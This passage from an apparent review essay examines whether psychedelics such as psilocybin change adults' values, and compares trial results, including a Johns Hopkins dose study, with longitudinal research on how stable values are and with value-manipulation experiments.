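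Six years later, researchers are still split on the question, according to Lorenzo Pasquini, a neuroscientist at UCSF who spoke to Scientific American for *How psilocybin alters consciousness to create a sense of ‘oneness’*. He said Stoliker's study hints that conscious experience is important but does not settle the question.

The argument was about treatment, and it applies a little differently to values. A depressed patient doesn't need a reason to feel better. But suppose Helen woke up from an operation caring more about her brother and less about her career, with no idea why. She might well regard the change as a side effect and ask when it would wear off. Kähönen argues that people can't be reasoned into valuing nature or art for its own sake and have to come to see its value through experience. If so, a trip can give someone a reason to change their values, which a change in synapses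 without any experience cannot do.

This shows why people might want the experience and stand by a change that came with it, but not that the brain needs the experience for values to change. People's priorities also shift with age, illness and parenthood, often without any moment they could point to as the cause.

### Dose and spiritual practice at Johns Hopkins

The best experiment on what makes these changes last is a 2018 trial by Griffiths and colleagues. They recruited 75 healthy people willing to start a spiritual practice that included meditation and keeping a journal, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 25.

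| Group | Psilocybin per 70 kg, in two sessions | Support for spiritual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 1 mg, then 1 mg | Standard |
| High dose | 20 mg, then 30 mg | Standard |
| High dose, more support | 20 mg, then 30 mg | High |

Everyone received some psilocybin, and the researchers worded their instructions to limit what participants and staff expected from each session. After six months, both high-dose groups had gained much more than the low-dose group on questionnaires about gratitude, forgiveness, closeness to other people, purpose in life and everyday spiritual experience. People who knew the participants also rated them more favourably.

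This trial provides stronger evidence of lasting change than the King's trial. It compared participants' questionnaire scores with their own earlier scores, included a comparison group, and followed people for half a year, and outside observers' reports agreed with the participants'. The low-dose group also meditated and kept journals, so those practices with standard support don't explain the difference. Still, participants could probably tell whether their dose was high and may have told the observers. Gratitude and forgiveness are also attitudes rather than values.

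The trial provides weaker evidence about practice than about dose, because no group combined the low dose with high support. Such a group would have shown how much the extra meetings and encouragement achieve without a high dose. With 25 people in each group, a comparison of the two high-dose groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. People who had stronger mystical-type experiences changed the most, as did people who practised more. But participants partly chose how much to meditate, and those who already felt transformed had more reason to continue.

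### Which steps researchers have tested on values

Much of the evidence for these explanations comes from studies of well-being, depression or mice. The table separates this evidence from results on values or closely related outcomes.

| Step | Values or something close | Mood or well-being | Animals or cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger sense of unity leads to more lasting change | Correlations only, with reported values, nature-relatedness and next-day mindset | Correlations only | Not testable |
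| Higher brain entropy leads to more lasting change | Not tested | Correlations in 28 people | Not tested |
| New connections make new priorities easier to learn | Not tested | No clear link in 15 people | Growth in several species; easier social learning in mice |
| Greater suggestibility passes on the values of guides and groups | Not tested; LSD makes imagined scenes more vivid | More suggestible patients improved more in one trial | Not testable |
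| Forgetting the trip weakens its effects | Not tested | Hint from eight people | No evidence here |
| Change can happen without a trip | Not tested | One patient on psilocybin; unclear result with ketamine | Some benefits in rodents |
| Support for spiritual practice makes change last | One trial, without a group for support alone | Same trial | Not testable |

Only two of the seven rows have any direct evidence in the values column, and in one of those it is purely correlational. Much of this gap would be easy to fill. A laboratory that already gives people psilocybin with a memory-blocking drug, or measures their brain entropy, could add a 40-item values questionnaire before the session and again six months later. If people who had forgotten the trip changed their priorities as much as people who remembered it, that would be strong evidence against unselfing and for growth in the brain.

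## How stable adult values are without psychedelics

People's answers about what matters to them change from one questionnaire to the next, even when nothing much has happened in between. Over decades, their values can change permanently as they grow older, have children or move abroad. Researchers need to know how large these ordinary changes are before they can say a change after psilocybin is unusual.

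### What "stable" can mean

Suppose four people rate the importance of three parts of life from 1 to 10, and do it again a year later.

| Person | Nature | Family | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 3 → 4 | 10 → 7 | 5 → 6 |
| Beth | 4 → 5 | 9 → 8 | 5 → 4 |
| Carlos | 5 → 6 | 8 → 9 | 3 → 4 |
| Dina | 6 → 7 | 7 → 10 | 9 → 8 |
| Average | 4.5 → 5.5 | 8.5 → 8.5 | 5.5 → 5.5 |

The average for nature rose by a point, but Dina still cares about it most and Amir least. Psychologists call this rank-order stability and measure it by correlating the two sets of scores. For nature, the correlation is 1. The average for family didn't change, but the order of the four people reversed, so the correlation is −1.

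Psychologists also compare each person's priorities with their earlier ones. Amir's rating of family fell by three points, but he still puts family first, success second and nature last. Dina used to put success above family and now does the opposite.

Trials of psychedelics mostly compare averages, so a trial with these results would show a change in how much people value nature and none in how much they value family, even though two of the four people changed most in how much they value family.

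### Following the same people for years

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave Schwartz's portrait questionnaire to 270 people in their twenties in Italy three times, at four-year intervals. The correlations between people's scores at successive tests, averaged across the ten values, were 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. On average, self-transcendence, conservation and power became more important to people, and achievement became less important.

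Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. Their value priorities were highly stable, except that women's conservation values became less stable after the age of 50. Changes in average ratings are harder to interpret. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, ratings fell for all four of Schwartz's groups of values. Priorities are relative, so they can't all fall, and people may just have given lower ratings the second time. Calder's survey of psychedelic users also relied on ratings, so part of the increase it found could be due to a general tendency to rate things higher after a good experience.

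*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) is the longest of these studies to measure separate values. It used the answers of 1,599 people who completed all seven rounds of a Dutch survey between 2008 and 2020. The correlation between their earlier and later scores averaged 0.53 after one year and was still 0.44 after twelve.

The correlation fell to 0.53 after one year and only to 0.44 after twelve. Steady change in values would have lowered it far more over twelve years than over one, so most of the mismatch must come from passing moods and imprecise measurement (two of the nine values had only one question each). If this noise explains the whole drop in the first year, the correlation between people's underlying values twelve years apart is about 0.83 (0.44 divided by 0.53). The true figure is lower if some values really did change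 in the first year.

The typical person's ranking of the nine values correlated at 0.70 with their own ranking twelve years earlier. But for a quarter of people the correlation was below 0.47, and for at least one it was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. Either careless answers or a complete change in someone's life can produce a correlation like that.

Values changed more in younger people. The typical correlation between a person's earlier and later rankings of their values was 0.51 for people born from 1980 to 1992 and 0.72 for those born from 1946 to 1964. Over the twelve years, the importance of universalism rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in the younger generation and 0.06 in the older one. Based on how much people's scores vary, these increases are very roughly 0.4 and 0.1 standard deviations.

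Only about a quarter of the people who answered in 2008 answered every round through 2020, and they may have been unusually public-spirited. Smallenbroek and Stanciu therefore analysed answers from all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered the same survey at least once. They also found that universalism became more important throughout adulthood, and that younger people changed more. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that in Germany all four groups of values changed up to the age of 40, over periods of 18 and 26 years.

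Personality traits follow a similar pattern. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and estimated that trait scores taken about seven years apart correlate at 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

Many participants in psychedelic research are students or in their twenties, when values are moving toward self-transcendence anyway, but this drift is too slow to matter in most of the studies. At the rate Leijen and colleagues found in the youngest generation, universalism would rise by about 0.03 standard deviations in a year, which is a much smaller problem than short-term fluctuation.

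### Lasting change and passing fluctuation

A person might rate equality at 5 out of 10 one year and 7 two years later. If they have changed their mind, their next answer should be close to 7. If the 7 was a passing fluctuation, their next answer should be closer to their usual level. It therefore takes three answers to tell a lasting change from a passing one.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied this reasoning to 183 questions that an American survey had asked the same people three times over four years. Across 536 sets of answers, a model in which people only fluctuate around a fixed baseline fitted best in 71% of cases, and a model with lasting change fitted best in 16%. The rest were unclear.

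Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, using six surveys that mostly ran for much longer. A model in which people change permanently fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, but the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that both sides of the debate should have asked how much people change, rather than whether they do. Using 609 questions from seven surveys, they compared lasting differences between people with lasting changes within people, excluding temporary fluctuations. Lasting change within people made up about 9% of the remaining variation for the typical question, and no more than 26% for any question. Most of the questions concern attitudes, beliefs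 and habits, so they are only a rough guide to values in Schwartz's sense.

Researchers who study psychedelics usually measure people's values only once before the drug, so they don't know whether that score was typical of the person. Smallenbroek and Stanciu estimate an average correlation of 0.75 between people's values scores six weeks apart. With that correlation, people who start one standard deviation below average should score about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to it six weeks later, even if they take no drug.

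The effect may be larger for values people care less about. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024) tested 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people considered more important were more stable. This may help explain why low ratings tended to rise in Calder's survey.

Two baseline scores a few months apart, and two follow-up scores at least as far apart, would show much more clearly whether someone's scores had moved to a new level.

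### What changes adult values

Leijen and colleagues cite studies of people's values before and after an earthquake, a terrorist incident, migration, university and the birth of a child. *Value incoherence precedes value change* notes that the changes can be short-lived and reverse. They can also be small, even after several years of education. Edelmann and colleagues cite a study in which the largest effect was a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations in moral relativism, from completing a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences compared with having no degree.

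People are not randomly assigned to emigrate or go to graduate school, and they tend to choose experiences that suit them. Smallenbroek and colleagues describe a study that tested English police trainees before their training and again nine months later. It suggested that people are more likely to develop values they already hold. Someone who books a psychedelic retreat may likewise have begun to value nature and spirituality more before they arrive.

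The average importance that a whole population gives a value can change too. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* reports that equality fell in importance more than any other value in those years, although surveys found that antiracist attitudes were becoming more common. A change in attitudes therefore doesn't always show which way a value has moved, and the same could be true after someone takes a psychedelic.

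Experiments give better evidence about causes. Milton Rokeach, a psychologist at Michigan State University, tried to change students' values by making them dissatisfied with their own answers. According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), Rokeach told students who had ranked freedom high and equality low that they valued freedom for themselves but not for others. He also told them that opponents of civil rights showed the largest gap between the two rankings.

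In a later experiment, McLellan randomly assigned people to one of four versions of this procedure or to a control group, and tested their values and racial attitudes again after four weeks. McLellan notes that the basic procedure had already raised people's rankings of equality and freedom. But people who have just been told that their answers make them look selfish have an obvious reason to rank equality higher next time, and they could easily remember that reason a month later.

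*Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) reports three experiments with 142 students in total. Some students did half an hour of exercises on the importance of helping others, which included persuading themselves that it matters. The others did exercises about how flexible personality is. The first group came to rate benevolence as more important, in both the United States and Israel. In one experiment these students were also more willing to volunteer, and in another the increase in that rating lasted at least four weeks.

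This control group is better than one given an inert capsule, because both groups did something that seemed worthwhile and the control students had no reason to feel left out. But the students could still guess what answer the researchers wanted, and it is easy to say you would volunteer when you don't yet have to do it. The experiments were also small, averaging fewer than 50 students each, and small experiments that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

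Even so, the result weakens the case that a four-week rise in a value shows something special about psychedelics. The effect of half an hour of exercises lasted as long as the increase in how much people valued family in Calder's survey, and the exercise study had a randomised comparison group, which the survey lacked.

Researchers know little about whether value changes produced in experiments last. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments, mostly with students. Only two had a delayed follow-up, one after four weeks and the other after three months. Most of the 25 tried to strengthen self-transcendence, which is also the change people would most like to appear to have made.

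Near-death experiences look like the closest natural parallel to a psychedelic session, since they are also brief and people often say the experience transformed them. But the study of cardiac arrest patients, like the King's trial, relied on people's own judgements of how much they had changed. Large surveys that ask thousands of people about their values every year or two could provide better evidence. Some respondents will nearly die between rounds, and researchers could compare the change in their scores with the change among similar people who stayed well.

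Psychotherapy is a useful comparison for psychedelic treatment because both involve preparation, attention and a wish to change. In both the Los Angeles follow-up and the escitalopram trial, patients who had therapy without a full dose of a psychedelic also seemed to change. Neither study had an untreated group, so it is unclear whether the therapy was responsible. Either way, a trial of psilocybin with therapy needs a comparison group that gets the therapy too.

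### Comparing the sizes

The table gives some of these changes in standard deviations. The figure for universalism is the rough estimate above, and the one for family is based on an assumed standard deviation of about 1.8 points in people's ratings.

| What changed | Size | Period | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, beliefs and values in six surveys (Lersch) | 0.07 | 10 years | None |
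| Universalism, Dutch adults born 1980–1992 (Leijen and colleagues) | About 0.4 | 12 years | None |
| Moral relativism after certain graduate degrees | 0.2 | Several years | People without a degree |
| Openness after first psychedelic use, Berlin students | 0.19 | 1 year | Students who had never used one |
| Nature-relatedness after a psychedelic, Kettner's survey | 0.14 | 2 weeks | None |
| Importance of family after a psychedelic or MDMA, Calder's survey | About 0.3 | 4 weeks | None |
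| Non-physicalist belief after a ceremony, Timmermann's survey | 0.46 | 6 months | None |

The rise in the importance of family in Calder's survey isn't directly comparable with Lersch's average rate of change, although it equals about four decades of change at that rate. Lersch's figure leaves out changes that soon reverse, while a single follow-up after four weeks includes them. The comparison would be fair only if the rise were still there years later, and most of the other gains in Calder's survey were no longer detectable after four weeks.

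The largest psychedelic result, the rise in reported concern for others in the King's trial, can't be placed on this scale. The long surveys didn't include questions about how much people thought they had changed, so nobody knows how people would score on the Life Changes Inventory after an ordinary year. Adding the inventory to one round of a long-running survey would show how much change people report without a drug, and how well their reports match the change in their survey scores.

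### From one person to adults in general

Hofmann's businessman may really have stopped being a materialist after LSD. If so, at least some adults' values can change a lot quickly. That wouldn't show that adult values are easy to change in general, just as a few people learning a language at seventy doesn't show that most seventy-year-olds could.

If 5 in every 100 people who took psilocybin moved two standard deviations toward universalism and the other 95 didn't move at all, the average would rise by 0.1 standard deviations. A trial that compared final scores would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect that reliably. A smaller trial could correctly report no significant difference between groups, even though those five people had changed a lot and might accurately describe the drug as the most important event of their adult lives.

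The average change can also be zero because people change in opposite directions. Someone who has neglected their family might start to put it first, while someone who has given up everything for their family might start to prioritize their own needs. If psilocybin raised half the participants' scores on a value by 0.5 standard deviations and lowered the other half's by the same amount, a comparison of averages would show no effect.

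Researchers could detect this from the spread of people's changes. If scores normally correlate at 0.75 over six weeks, they would correlate at only about 0.67 in the psilocybin group. The variance of the changes would be 50% larger than on placebo, and detecting that would take about 190 people in each group. No single trial of psilocybin and values has come close to that size, but researchers could pool several trials if the trials used the same questionnaire. They would also need a second follow-up to check that people's new scores had lasted, because a drug that only made answers more erratic would also increase the spread.

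The stable values found in the long surveys may partly reflect stable circumstances. Most people stay in similar jobs, families and neighbourhoods for years, and *Value incoherence precedes value change* suggests that adults keep values that suit their circumstances. Vaisey and Kiley themselves say that settled attitudes could change for good if circumstances did. Their results are good evidence that adults' outlooks seldom change much in ordinary life, but much weaker evidence that nothing could change them.

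### Fixed values that come to mind more often

If nature permanently counts for more in a woman's decisions than it used to, her values have changed in Schwartz's sense, even if the change is described as only a shift in how much weight her deepest values carry. Perhaps a psychedelic leaves those values unchanged and only alters how readily they come to mind, but that is a different claim from saying it alters their weight.

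Russo and colleagues distinguish a value's importance from its accessibility, which is how easily it can be brought to mind. They note that a film or song can activate a value that someone doesn't usually consider important, and that the person will probably rate it higher if asked straight afterwards. A psychedelic session could work like a very long, very moving film. Someone who reconnects with an old value might also be thinking about it more often without ranking it any higher.

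A fairly simple experiment could test whether psilocybin makes a value more important to people or only keeps it on their minds. Three months after a trial, a random half of each group would spend ten minutes writing about their relatives before rating how important family is to them. Suppose that without the writing, the psilocybin group rates family at 8.6 and the placebo group at 8.0. If psilocybin had only kept family on people's minds, the writing should raise the placebo group's rating toward 8.6 and barely change the psilocybin group's. If psilocybin had made family more important to them, both ratings might rise, perhaps to 8.9 for psilocybin and 8.3 for placebo, and the gap would remain.

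Researchers could also ask people to choose between options that state the trade-off, such as keeping their full salary or taking a 20% pay cut for an extra day a week with their family. The question would remind everyone of both money and family, so it would be hard to attribute a difference between the groups to one group having forgotten about family. To measure accessibility more directly, researchers could message people at random times of day and ask what they were just thinking about.
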